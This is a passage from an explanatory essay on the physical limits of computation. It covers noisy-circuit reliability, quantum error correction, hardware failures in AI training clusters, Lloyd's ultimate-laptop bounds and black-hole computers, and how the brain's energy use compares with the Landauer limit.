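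He worked this out for a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. If each basic component failed once in 200 operations, the machine would need bundles of about 14,000 wires and some 42,000 times as many components, which was hopelessly impractical in 1952. But making the bundles 25 per cent larger would make the machine about 1,600 times as reliable. Most of the extra components are needed to make bad components usable at all, and greater reliability then takes relatively few more.

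Later theorems bounded the overhead for functions in general. *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) showed that almost all functions need only a constant factor more noisy gates than perfect ones, and cited earlier results that no function needs more than a logarithmic factor. That factor grows slowly, and is only twice as large for a circuit of a trillion gates as for one of a million. Some functions do need a logarithmic factor, including parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. *On a lower bound* (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, 1991) repaired a faulty proof of this result for parity. Parity needs the extra gates because a mistake about any single input changes the answer.

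Noise also makes circuits deeper, and therefore slower. *Signal propagation and noisy circuits* (Evans and Schulman, 1999) derives a minimum for the added depth from the loss of information at each gate. When a signal passes through a gate with error rate ε, at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of its information about an earlier input survives. A long chain of gates therefore loses nearly all of that information unless it also travels by other routes. Gates with k inputs can multiply the number of routes by k at each layer, so the information can last only if k(1 − 2ε)² is greater than 1. For three-input gates, this rules out error rates above about 21 per cent. That limit is weaker than 1/6, but it applies to all circuits, not only formulas.

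Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, works through the proof and compares the minimum circuit depth with and without noise. For large circuits, noise multiplies the minimum depth by about 1/(1 + log c / log k), where k is the number of inputs per gate, c = (1 − 2ε)² and ε is the error rate. With three-input gates, the minimum depth increases by 4 per cent at an error rate of 1 per cent, and by 68 per cent at an error rate of 10 per cent.

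Nobody knew how to build circuits that efficient when Hajek and Weller wrote. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the known method used about 31 per cent of its layers for correction, while the proven minimum was 0.2 per cent. So the theory establishes that circuits can be made reliable with a manageable amount of correction, but gives only a rough idea of the least amount needed.

Ordinary computers need very little redundancy because their parts are so reliable. Server memory typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, an overhead of 12.5 per cent, which lets it correct any single flipped bit and detect any two.

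### Errors that strike together

All of these results assume that components fail independently. Suppose each of three copies is wrong 1 per cent of the time, but one error in twenty has a common cause and affects all three at once. A majority vote removes most of the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so the result is wrong about 0.08 per cent of the time. With a hundred copies, it would still be wrong 0.05 per cent of the time. Similarly, voting among copies of a program can't correct a bug they share, because they all give the same wrong answer.

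Von Neumann called it unrealistic to assume that every component fails at the same constant rate, regardless of its inputs, age and surroundings. He also worried about feedback. If a wire's signal returns to the gate it came from, an error can circulate and reinforce itself, so his design shuffles the wires in each bundle.

Engineers can reduce shared failures by giving copies separate power supplies, placing them far apart, or having different teams write the software. But no theorem guarantees that the remaining failures are independent, and the most important shared causes are often ones nobody anticipated.

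### Why correcting errors gives off heat

Von Neumann wanted a thermodynamic theory of error, like the one Szilard and Shannon had begun for information, and admitted he didn't have one. The Landauer limit provides part of such a theory.

Suppose noise flips each of three copies of a bit with a probability of 1 per cent per round. The correcting circuit compares the copies, finds either that all agree or that copy one, two or three is the odd one out, and resets any odd one. The copies then no longer show which of them, if any, had differed, so that information must be held elsewhere until it is erased. It averages 0.24 bits per round, so each round must eventually release at least 0.24 times the Landauer limit as heat, or about 7 × 10⁻²² joules at room temperature. If the probability of a flip were only 10⁻¹⁵, the minimum would be more than a trillion times smaller.

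Even a reversible computer can't avoid this, because random motion in the surroundings caused the flips, and the machine can't reverse that motion. A machine that corrects its errors therefore works like a refrigerator, because it has to keep pumping out the entropy that noise brings in.

In practice, the correcting circuits are inefficient and use far more energy than this minimum. A machine with 42,000 times as many components would use roughly 42,000 times as much power, whatever the entropy of its errors.

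### Correcting quantum errors

For a time, it seemed that quantum computers might have no way to correct errors. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and it can drift slightly as well as flip. Making three copies and taking a majority vote doesn't work, because quantum mechanics does not allow copying an unknown state, and reading a qubit destroys the combination.

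Without error correction, noise makes long quantum computations pointless. The Quantum Insider's *How Noise Limits The Size of Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports a theoretical result that only the last few layers of a noisy quantum circuit have much influence on its output, because accumulated noise erases the effects of earlier layers. Von Neumann's memory element loses its stored bit in much the same way.

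In 1995, Peter Shor found a way to correct quantum errors by spreading one qubit's state over nine qubits. The machine measures only relations between the qubits, such as whether two neighbours agree, which reveals errors but not the stored state. The measurement also turns a small drift into either a complete flip, which the machine can undo, or no error at all. Several groups then proved a threshold theorem: a large enough code can make a quantum computation as reliable as desired if every operation, including those that correct errors, has an error rate below a certain value.

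For the surface code, a widely used design that arranges qubits in a square grid, this fault-tolerance threshold is around 1 per cent per operation. The code's size is measured by its distance d, the smallest number of errors that can change the stored state without detection. If p is the hardware's error rate and t is the threshold, the protected qubit's error rate is roughly proportional to (p/t)^((d+1)/2). Increasing d by two therefore divides this error rate by about t/p. A bigger code helps only if the hardware's error rate is below the threshold, because above it the bigger code adds errors faster than it can correct them.

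In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (*Nature*, December 2024), Google's quantum computing group demonstrated the favourable side of the threshold, where adding physical qubits reduces the error. On a chip called Willow, the group stored one protected qubit in codes of distance 3, 5 and 7. Each increase in distance divided the error rate by 2.14 on average, and at distance 7, which took 101 physical qubits, the rate was 0.143 per cent per correction cycle. The protected qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. In earlier experiments, the additional parts had usually introduced more errors than the correction removed.

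Error correction still requires many physical qubits. If the same improvement continued, reaching one error per million cycles would require a code distance of 27, which uses 1,457 physical qubits for each protected one. In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit encryption key would take just under a million physical qubits running for less than a week, assuming an error rate of 0.1 per cent per operation.

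The Google team also tested how far the assumption of independent errors holds. They used a simpler code that protects against only one kind of error, which let them reach a distance of 29. The error rate stopped falling at about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle because roughly once an hour, or every three billion cycles, something the team had not identified disturbed many qubits at once.

Other hardware crossed the threshold in 2025. A team at the University of Science and Technology of China reached distance 7 on its own superconducting chip, with an improvement factor of 1.4. A Harvard-led group used up to 448 atoms held by laser light and reported an improvement factor of 2.14 over a few rounds of correction. Quantinuum's Helios, a machine with 98 charged atoms, had an error rate of about 0.08 per cent for two-qubit operations, roughly a tenth of the surface code's threshold. Google's researchers used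 machine learning to readjust a chip continually while it corrected errors, which made its error rate 3.5 times as stable when they deliberately let the settings drift. This addresses von Neumann's worry about components whose failure rates change with time.

These experiments make it hard to argue that quantum noise cannot be overcome. But most of them protected stored information or ran short computations, and a useful machine would have to keep its error rate below the threshold through billions of operations on thousands of protected qubits.

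### Failures in AI training clusters

Training a large AI model is one calculation spread over thousands of processors, usually graphics chips (GPUs), which exchange results after every step. One failed processor usually stops all of them. Running everything three times would be too expensive, so operators save the model's state at intervals. After a failure, they replace the faulty machine and restart from the last save.

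*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training job on 16,384 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stops and faulty GPU memory another 72. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. The individual parts were fairly reliable, since at this rate a job on one GPU would stop about once every six years. With 100,000 GPUs, the same rate per GPU would mean a stop about every half hour.

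*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, by Apostolos Kokolis and colleagues at Meta, examines 11 months of records from two older research clusters. It projects a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes for one on 131,072. The Llama 3 run failed less often than projected for its size, so these figures depend a good deal on the hardware and how well the operators maintain it.

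A rule that John Young published in 1974 estimates the time lost. If each save takes S and failures come on average every M, the best schedule loses a fraction of about √(2S/M) of the machine's time, not counting restarts. With one-minute saves and a failure every three hours, the loss is about 10 per cent. With a failure every 14 minutes, it rises to 38 per cent, but five-second saves would reduce it to 11 per cent. A larger cluster fails more often, so it has to save and recover faster to remain worth having.

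Operators have managed this so far. ByteDance reported in 2025 that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97 per cent of its time on productive training. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes a system that keeps running with fewer chips when some fail. A failure now delays the work by tens of seconds, instead of the ten minutes or more once spent waiting for replacements. The system then runs at about 97 per cent of full speed until the replacements arrive.

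Silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result and no error message, is harder to deal with. In 2021, Harish Dixit and colleagues at Meta described a processor that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0. The right answer is 156, and the same processor got 1.1⁵² right. The result was supposed to be the size of a file, so the system treated the file as empty and lost the data.

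Meta attributed only six of the 419 stops in the Llama 3 run to silent corruption, but that count excludes any corruption that went unnoticed. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google's system repeated any step whose measurements looked suspicious and compared the results. It repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of those involved real hardware corruption, or roughly one in 6,700 of all steps. Selective repetition takes much less computation than voting on every step, but it misses any error too small to look suspicious.

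Small errors may not matter much in training a language model, because later steps can make up for earlier ones. Bank accounts and mathematical proofs do not tolerate errors in this way. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Jeffrey Ma and colleagues (2025) trained models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service for giving wrong results. Most of the errors changed the calculations only slightly, but the models ended up with different internal settings from those trained on healthy machines, and in some runs the error on the training data jumped suddenly.

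### Wall or price

If a computer's parts fail more often than a certain threshold rate, the computer can't be made reliable, because additional parts only add errors. Below that threshold, extra parts can make it more reliable, and the number needed rises very slowly as the required reliability increases. In von Neumann's table, bundles of 10,000 wires malfunction about once in six billion operations, and bundles of 20,000 wires about once in 4 × 10¹⁸. Ordinary transistors have error rates so far below the threshold that random errors alone are unlikely to limit the size of an intelligence.

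A machine of fixed size still cannot be perfectly reliable. Its chance of failure per operation is never zero, so it will eventually fail if it runs forever. To keep the total risk small, it would have to add redundancy as it runs, although von Neumann surmised that a memory's redundancy would have to grow only with the logarithm of the running time.

No comparable guarantee exists for errors with a common cause. A larger intelligence could protect itself against random faults with modest additional resources, but if all its parts shared a design flaw or a false belief, adding more parts would only make it repeat the same mistakes more consistently.

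## The one-kilogram computer at the limits of physics

A computer of fixed mass and size has a maximum speed and a maximum memory. In 2000 Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, estimated both for a one-kilogram, one-litre machine he called the "ultimate laptop". He based his estimates on the speed of light, Planck's constant, Boltzmann's constant and the gravitational constant, and assumed nothing about how the machine would be built. He warned that people might never come close to these limits.

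### How energy limits speed

A bit flips when a physical system moves from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. Physicists call two such states orthogonal, or distinct. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that a system with average energy E needs at least a time

t = h/4E

to reach a state distinct from its present one. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E counts upwards from the lowest energy the system can have. Lloyd writes the same quantity as πħ/2E, where ħ is h/2π.

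A quantum system can be in a combination of several energies. Each component behaves like a clock hand that turns at a rate proportional to its energy, so a component with zero energy stands still. The system reaches a state distinct from its starting state when the hands, weighted by their share of the combination, cancel out. In the simplest case, half the weight is on energy 0 and half on energy 2E, so the average is E. After a time h/4E, the hand for energy 2E has made half a turn and points opposite the stationary one, so the two cancel.

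It might seem possible to go faster by giving a small weight to a very high energy, whose hand turns very quickly. An older bound, which Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm published in 1945, did not rule this out. It depends on how widely the energies are spread, and the spread can be enormous even when the average is small. Margolus and Levitin ruled it out with a short calculation. If the energy Eₙ has weight pₙ, the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is

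S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−iEₙt/ħ)

For any x that is zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component and adding up gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When the system reaches a distinct state, S is zero, so its real and imaginary parts are both zero. The inequality then becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/(4E). A high-energy component's phase rotates quickly, but a low average energy leaves that component too little weight to cancel the others sooner.

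A system can keep up this rate only by going back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin found that each step in a long series of different states takes about h/2E, twice as long. One joule therefore allows at most 3 × 10³³ new states per second.

### Fifty orders of magnitude

The energy of one kilogram of matter is mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all of it went into flipping bits, the rate would be

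2mc²/(πħ) = 2 × 8.99 × 10¹⁶ / (π × 1.0545 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

Operations that go through more than two states would run at half this rate. Dividing the work among more processors does not change the total rate, because if a thousand gates share the energy equally, each runs a thousand times more slowly.

Lloyd estimates that a laptop of his day performed about 10¹⁰ operations per second, 40 orders of magnitude fewer than a one-kilogram computer at the limits of physics. He attributes the gap to the laptop having nearly all of its energy in the mass of its atoms, where it does no computing, and using billions of electrons to register a single bit. If computing power kept doubling every two years, engineers would close the gap in about 250 years, but he thinks the doubling is highly unlikely to continue.

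Single quantum systems already reach the bound for the little energy they use. In some early quantum computers, each bit was the spin of an atomic nucleus, which flipped in the shortest time that the energy of its interaction with a magnetic field allowed. These machines were slow only because that energy was tiny. Even so, reaching the bound exactly requires very special states. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that a system can never do so if noise gives every possible state some probability. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) points out that a useful computer also needs far more structure than a system that merely passes through distinct states. The theorem therefore does not show that a computer can run this fast.

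Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He combined E = mc² with the uncertainty principle to get mc²/h, or 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, which is exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Cryptographers still use it to work out how long a key must be to withstand guessing. But Lloyd cites critics who thought Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time. People often took that relation to mean that measuring energy precisely must take a long time, a view that Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm refuted in 1961. The relation actually limits how fast a state can change. Bremermann's limit also concerned the communication of bits, while the Margolus–Levitin theorem counts changes of state. Lloyd's machine would violate Bremermann's limit if that limit applied to all computing.

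### The memory of a hot litre

To find the greatest entropy, and so the largest memory, of a kilogram in a litre, Lloyd let all the matter turn into radiation, since light and other fast-moving particles can share out a given energy in far more ways than cold atoms can. If the radiation consists only of light, its energy depends on the volume V and the temperature T:

E = π²V(kT)⁴ / 15(ħc)³

An energy E of 9 × 10¹⁶ joules in one litre gives a temperature T of 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin. The entropy of light is 4E/3T, or 2.04 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin here. Dividing that by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

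The exact composition of the radiation has little effect on the memory, because entropy grows only with the fourth root of the number of kinds of particle. Ten thousand times as many kinds would increase it tenfold. The litre is nearly hot enough for electrons and positrons to appear, which would add somewhat to the memory.

Designers could avoid the heat by accepting a much smaller memory. A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each stored one bit, the memory would be about one two-millionth of the maximum. Lloyd estimates that the electrical forces within such matter would allow about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, or 10⁴⁰ operations per second in all. He expects engineers to come closer to the limit on memory than to the limit on speed, partly because quantum computers already store bits on single atoms.

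### The Bekenstein bound

Lloyd's figure for memory depends on a model of hot radiation. Jacob Bekenstein had proposed a more general limit in 1981, which applies whatever a system is made of. A system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

Bekenstein's argument uses black holes, regions where gravity is so strong that not even light escapes. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, which grows when something falls in. If someone drops a box into a hole just large enough to swallow it, the box's entropy disappears from view, and the hole's entropy rises by an amount proportional to the box's energy multiplied by the hole's radius. If the box held more entropy than that, dropping it in would lower the total, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. This rough argument gives a limit twice as high as the formula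 above, and a more careful one is needed to get the right factor. In 2008 Horacio Casini proved a version of the bound within quantum field theory, after defining entropy and energy as differences from those of empty space.

For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the Bekenstein bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. This is nearly 10¹¹ times what Lloyd's hot radiation could store, so the bound holds but barely constrains a machine of this size. A limit on how much information a region can store also does not automatically limit every way of sending information. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) examines messages sent to a receiver who can observe only part of space and time, and reports that some exotic forms of quantum communication can violate the bound.

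Gravity limits how much memory a fixed space can hold. Adding energy raises the limit in Bekenstein's formula, but it also adds mass, and a sphere of radius R becomes a black hole when its mass reaches Rc²/2G, where G is the gravitational constant. Putting that mass into the formula gives a maximum proportional to the sphere's surface area, about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre. A one-litre sphere could therefore hold at most 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits, and it would then contain seven times the mass of the Earth. Adding more mass would make the black hole larger without increasing the memory per square metre.

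### The black-hole computer

Lloyd also considered shrinking the machine while keeping its mass at one kilogram. The total number of operations per second does not change, because it depends only on energy. Memory falls, slowly at first. Squeezing the radiation into a tenth of its width reduces memory by a factor of 5.6. Signals cross the smaller machine sooner, so its parts can exchange information more often, which helps with calculations in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

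A one-kilogram computer can be compressed until it becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton.

| | Ordinary matter | Hot radiation | Black hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | about 10 cm | about 10 cm | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ m |
| Memory in bits | 10²⁵ | 2 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Operations per second | 10⁴⁰ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Operations per bit per second | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 10³⁴ |
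| Flips per bit while a signal crosses | 3 × 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ | fewer than one |

In the hot litre, each bit changes billions of times before a signal from it can reach the far side, so the machine works more like many separate processors. In the black hole, a signal travels around the horizon, the surface from which nothing returns, in less time than a bit takes to flip. This makes the black hole the closest of the three machines to a single processor, but its memory is only about five thousand terabytes, which an ordinary data centre can match.

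To run a program, someone would have to form the hole from matter in a chosen arrangement. The physics at the horizon would then process the information, and the answer would come out in the radiation that, according to Stephen Hawking's theory, all black holes emit as they evaporate. This works only if a black hole preserves the information that falls into it. Most theorists now think it does, but nobody has observed a black hole preserving information.

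A small black hole also evaporates almost at once. Lloyd puts the lifetime of a one-kilogram hole at about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, long enough for about 10³² operations. The lifetime grows with the cube of the mass. By the formula that Reilly and Lloyd use, a hole of roughly 300,000 tonnes would last a century and one with the mass of the Sun would last 2 × 10⁶⁷ years, so getting an answer within a human lifetime would require a small hole.

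### Heat and errors

Lloyd compares the one-kilogram, one-litre computer to a thermonuclear explosion and to "a little piece of the Big Bang". At 590 million kelvin, it would be nearly 40 times as hot as the centre of the Sun, and its radiation would exert about a thousand times the pressure there. Its energy would equal that released by about 21 million tonnes of TNT. Lloyd assumes complete control over every particle in it, which he admits is not currently possible. Quantum computers work at low energies and temperatures because engineers can control them precisely only under those conditions.

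Errors are the other obstacle. To correct them, the computer has to get rid of entropy, which it can do only through its surface. Lloyd calculates that even if the hot litre radiates as strongly as its temperature permits, it can tolerate no more than about one error in 10¹⁰ operations. The charged-atom quantum computer Helios makes about eight million times as many errors per two-qubit operation. A machine that achieved the required rate would also need 4 × 10²⁶ watts flowing in and out, slightly more than the Sun's entire output. It would use the energy equivalent of its own mass in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that such a machine would have to run below the maximum speed.

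Making the machine bigger doesn't solve this, because the number of operations grows with its energy while the errors still leave through its surface. In Lloyd's general formula, the tolerable error rate is roughly one divided by the number of times a bit flips while a signal crosses the machine, so a machine has to be more accurate if its bits flip more times during that crossing.

Twenty-five years later, a paper by Lloyd and Michele Reilly weakened the case for such machines. An error with a small probability ε adds about ε log₂(1/ε) bits of entropy per operation, because the machine must locate the error as well as undo it. Lloyd's earlier estimate had counted only one bit per error. Under the new count, the hot one-litre computer could tolerate only about one error in 3 × 10¹¹ operations, a limit about 40 times stricter than the earlier one.

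Reilly and Lloyd also count the blank bits used in error correction as memory. Each round of correction uses up fresh blank bits, so a physical machine that makes errors needs a supply that grows in proportion to the length of the computation, however rare the errors are. In the standard theory of computing, by contrast, a long calculation may need very little memory. A physical machine can get blank bits by erasing old ones, which releases heat, or it can store its record of errors until the memory is full.

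Errors make a black hole nearly unworkable as a computer, because the number of operations in its lifetime grows with the fourth power of its mass, while its storage grows only with the square. To avoid filling up with errors, it must make fewer than about (m/M)² errors per operation, where M is its mass and m is the Planck mass, 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms. For a one-kilogram hole that is one error in 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, and a heavier hole would need an even lower error rate. Only half of the hole's energy is available for computing, since the other half is heat, but this makes a difference of no more than a factor of two.

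Reading the answer from a black hole may be just as hard. The early radiation looks completely random, and the results start to become readable only after half of the hole's lifetime. Reilly and Lloyd cite work by Daniel Harlow, Patrick Hayden and Scott Aaronson suggesting that black holes scramble information much as a good cipher does, so decoding the radiation could require an enormous computation. In 2000 Lloyd left open whether anyone could program a black hole, but by 2025 he and Reilly found it hard to imagine how anyone could, even in principle. The black hole is still useful for calculating how much information a region can hold, but there is little reason to treat it as a future computer.

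### Computing through only a few distinct states

Heat and errors affect whether a machine could reach Lloyd's figure. Whether the figure is a maximum is a separate question. The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how many distinct states a system can pass through per second, and Lloyd's calculation treats each operation as a move to a new distinct state. *Ultimate Limits to Computation* (2021) states this assumption explicitly, noting that Lloyd's gates are quantum versions of ordinary logic gates, whose states are always distinct.

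Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that a quantum computer need not work this way. His machine has working qubits and a clock, which is a row of other qubits containing a single 1. The position of the 1 shows how many steps of the program have run. Jordan starts the 1 in a combination of many positions instead of the usual single position, forming a wave about as wide as the program is long.

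Suppose the program has a million steps. Jordan adds about a million idle steps before it and a million after it. The wave starts within the first idle stretch, where no part of it has computed anything. It then moves along the row until it lies within the last idle stretch, and by then every part of it has finished the program. Because the wave is so wide, its shape at one moment overlaps heavily with its shape a few steps later. The machine passes through only about three distinct states, as it would for a program of a billion steps.

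A wide wave can also have very little energy. In Jordan's basic design, a program with G steps runs at a speed proportional to 1/G, but the average energy falls as 1/G². The number of steps per second for each joule therefore grows with G, without any upper limit. Nobody can say when a particular step happens, and one might expect this to put the steps in the wrong order. It doesn't, because the uncertainties are linked: in every part of the wave, the fifth step follows the fourth. (The wave spreads out as it travels, so Jordan also works through an example with two million idle steps at each end for every million steps of program. A final reading would then find the program complete at least 88 per cent of the time.)

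Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, reached a similar conclusion from a much smaller example. In it, one qubit solves a problem faster than the limit for classical hardware by using states that are not fully distinct. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports both Lloyd's limit and Jordan's conclusion that energy alone does not determine how fast a computer can run.

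Jordan does not think this makes unlimited speed possible. His designs give more steps per joule, but getting more steps per second at the same energy would require the forces between the parts to grow at least in proportion to G. He leaves open whether any design can avoid this, and whether such a low-energy machine could tolerate noise. The simplest version of the clock also needs one qubit for every step, and a more compact clock requires more qubits to interact at once.

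Energy alone does not provide the limit, but taking space into account may restore it. *The maximum distinctness of physical systems* (2021) answers Jordan's kind of argument by considering the signals in a fast computer. The computer's parts have to be small and close together, so each signal must fit into a small space, and in quantum mechanics confining something to a small space requires momentum and therefore energy. Jordan's wave spreads each signal out along its path but leaves it just as narrow from side to side, so every step still needs some minimum energy. This is a good reply for any computer that sends signals through space. It also partly agrees with Jordan, who had said that a limit would need an extra assumption of this kind.

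Jordan suggested a limit based on how densely bits can be packed and how fast signals can travel. Two neighbouring bits cannot interact in less time than light takes to travel between them. Lloyd's hot litre holds 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, which puts neighbours about 3.6 × 10⁻¹² metres apart. Light covers that distance in 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds, so each bit could interact with a neighbour about 8 × 10¹⁹ times per second, for a total of roughly 2 × 10⁵¹ interactions per second. That is within a factor of four of Lloyd's figure, although the calculation doesn't use the Margolus–Levitin theorem. Lloyd's number is therefore probably about right for the hot litre, even if his argument for it has a gap. Jordan doubts that the same check works for the black hole, because the distance between neighbouring bits may have no clear meaning where gravity and quantum effects are both strong.

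The theorem sets a physical limit that could be overturned only by overturning quantum mechanics. The figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second is less secure because it also assumes that every operation produces a distinct state, so it is better described as an estimate for a machine that works that way.

The exception might not help an intelligence much. Jordan's machine delivers its answer only at the end, and anyone who checked the clock halfway through would find it at a random step and destroy the wave. A mind that takes in new observations and acts on them must keep entering states that an outside observer can tell apart, and the Margolus–Levitin bound limits how often it can do that.

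## The human brain compared with the thermodynamic limit

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, a little more than Lloyd's imagined computer, and runs on about 20 watts. Estimates of the energy it uses per step of computation range from under a thousand to over a billion times the Landauer limit, depending mainly on what counts as a step.

### How many bits 20 watts could erase

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A system that spent 20 watts on nothing but erasing bits at this limit could erase

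20 / (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Nobody knows how many bits a brain erases, so researchers instead count events at synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), the AI engineer Jacob Cannell estimates about 10¹⁴ of these events per second. At that rate, the brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per event, about 67 million times the thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit. A brain operating at the limit with the same energy use would erase about eight megabytes of data per event.

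The ratio falls as the estimated event rate rises. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, assume 10¹¹ neurons, each firing 10 times per second through 1,000 synapses, or 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. They also count the molecules that carry the signal across each synapse, about 10,000 per event. Counting only the information in the neurons' electrical pulses, they get a few trillion operations per second.

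| What counts as a step | Steps per second | Joules per step | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bit in the pulses | 3 × 10¹² | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 2 billion |
| A synaptic event, low estimate | 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 67 million |
| A synaptic event, high estimate | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.7 million |
| A signalling molecule | 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 670 |

Counting molecules probably overstates the computation, because thousands of them together carry a single message. Ten firings per second also looks high, since Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for perhaps 1 per cent of its neurons to be strongly active at once. A ratio in the millions or tens of millions is therefore more plausible than 670, although it would be five times lower if each event processed five bits.

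The energy budget also limits how much the brain can compute. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, derives a ceiling by assuming that every arithmetic operation erases at least one bit, in which case 20 watts can power at most 6.7 × 10²¹ operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that such a ceiling was like using the world's population to bound the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. He still found it a helpful answer to people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

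### What holds neurons back

A neuron pumps sodium out and potassium in, which charges its membrane like a battery. A signal opens channels that let these ions leak back, and the pumps then use ATP, the cell's fuel, to restore the charge. In 1998 Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson estimated from measurements in the eye of a blowfly that sending one bit across a synapse took about 10,000 ATP molecules, and sending it by electrical signals within a neuron took one to ten million. Each ATP molecule supplies about 20 kT, so the energy per bit was roughly 300,000 times the Landauer limit at the synapse and 30 to 300 million times the limit within the neuron. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy for communication as for computation.

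Noise increases the energy needed to send precise signals. Ion channels are proteins that open and shut partly at random because of heat. Averaging over more channels reduces the noise, but doubling the precision takes about four times as many. Noise also limits how thin an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, can be. Aldo Faisal, John White and Laughlin showed in 2005 that in axons less than about 0.1 micrometres in diameter, a single channel that opens by chance can set off a false signal.

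Thicker axons carry signals faster but take up more room. In an axon without insulation, speed grows with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the diameter and 16 times the volume. Signals in the fastest insulated axons travel at about 100 metres per second and could cross a 10-centimetre brain in a millisecond, compared with a third of a nanosecond for light.

The brain's 20 watts must come from food and amount to about 410 kilocalories a day, around a fifth of what a resting body uses. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 that our ancestors would have had to eat for more than nine hours a day to feed a brain of modern size on raw food. Limited energy may explain why neurons are slow. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) estimates that hardware equivalent to the brain but running a million times faster, at the same energy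 per event, would need about 10 megawatts.

| Constraint | For neurons | For any matter |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | randomly opening channels | thermal jostling, which depends on temperature |
| Signalling | pumping ions after every pulse | no minimum for moving a bit, kT ln 2 for erasing one |
| Delay | about 100 metres per second at best | the speed of light |
| Power | what the body can eat | the available energy and the removal of heat |

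An artificial system inherits only the constraints in the right-hand column.

### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Jake Cannell estimates that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware could improve enormously after AI matched people. Cannell's estimate implies that AI would match people only once ordinary chips had little room left to improve, so it couldn't then advance rapidly by redesigning its hardware. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a reader who was impressed by Cannell's essay but couldn't judge the physics offered to pay anyone who would review it.

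Cannell begins with the energy needed to switch a bit reliably. He calculates that a bit with an energy of 0.1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules) fails about one time in a hundred, and that a reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. He says that the limit itself is enough only for a switch that fails half the time or takes forever. He is right that erasing a bit at exactly the limit would take forever, but wrong about reliability, because kT ln 2 is the minimum energy for a reset that always works.

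The pseudonymous blogger DaemonicSigil makes a related objection in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). The energy that holds a reliable bit in place need not be wasted when a machine erases the bit, as the experiment by Jun and colleagues showed. Cannell answers that conventional computers waste all of this energy, which is true, but the laws of thermodynamics don't require them to.

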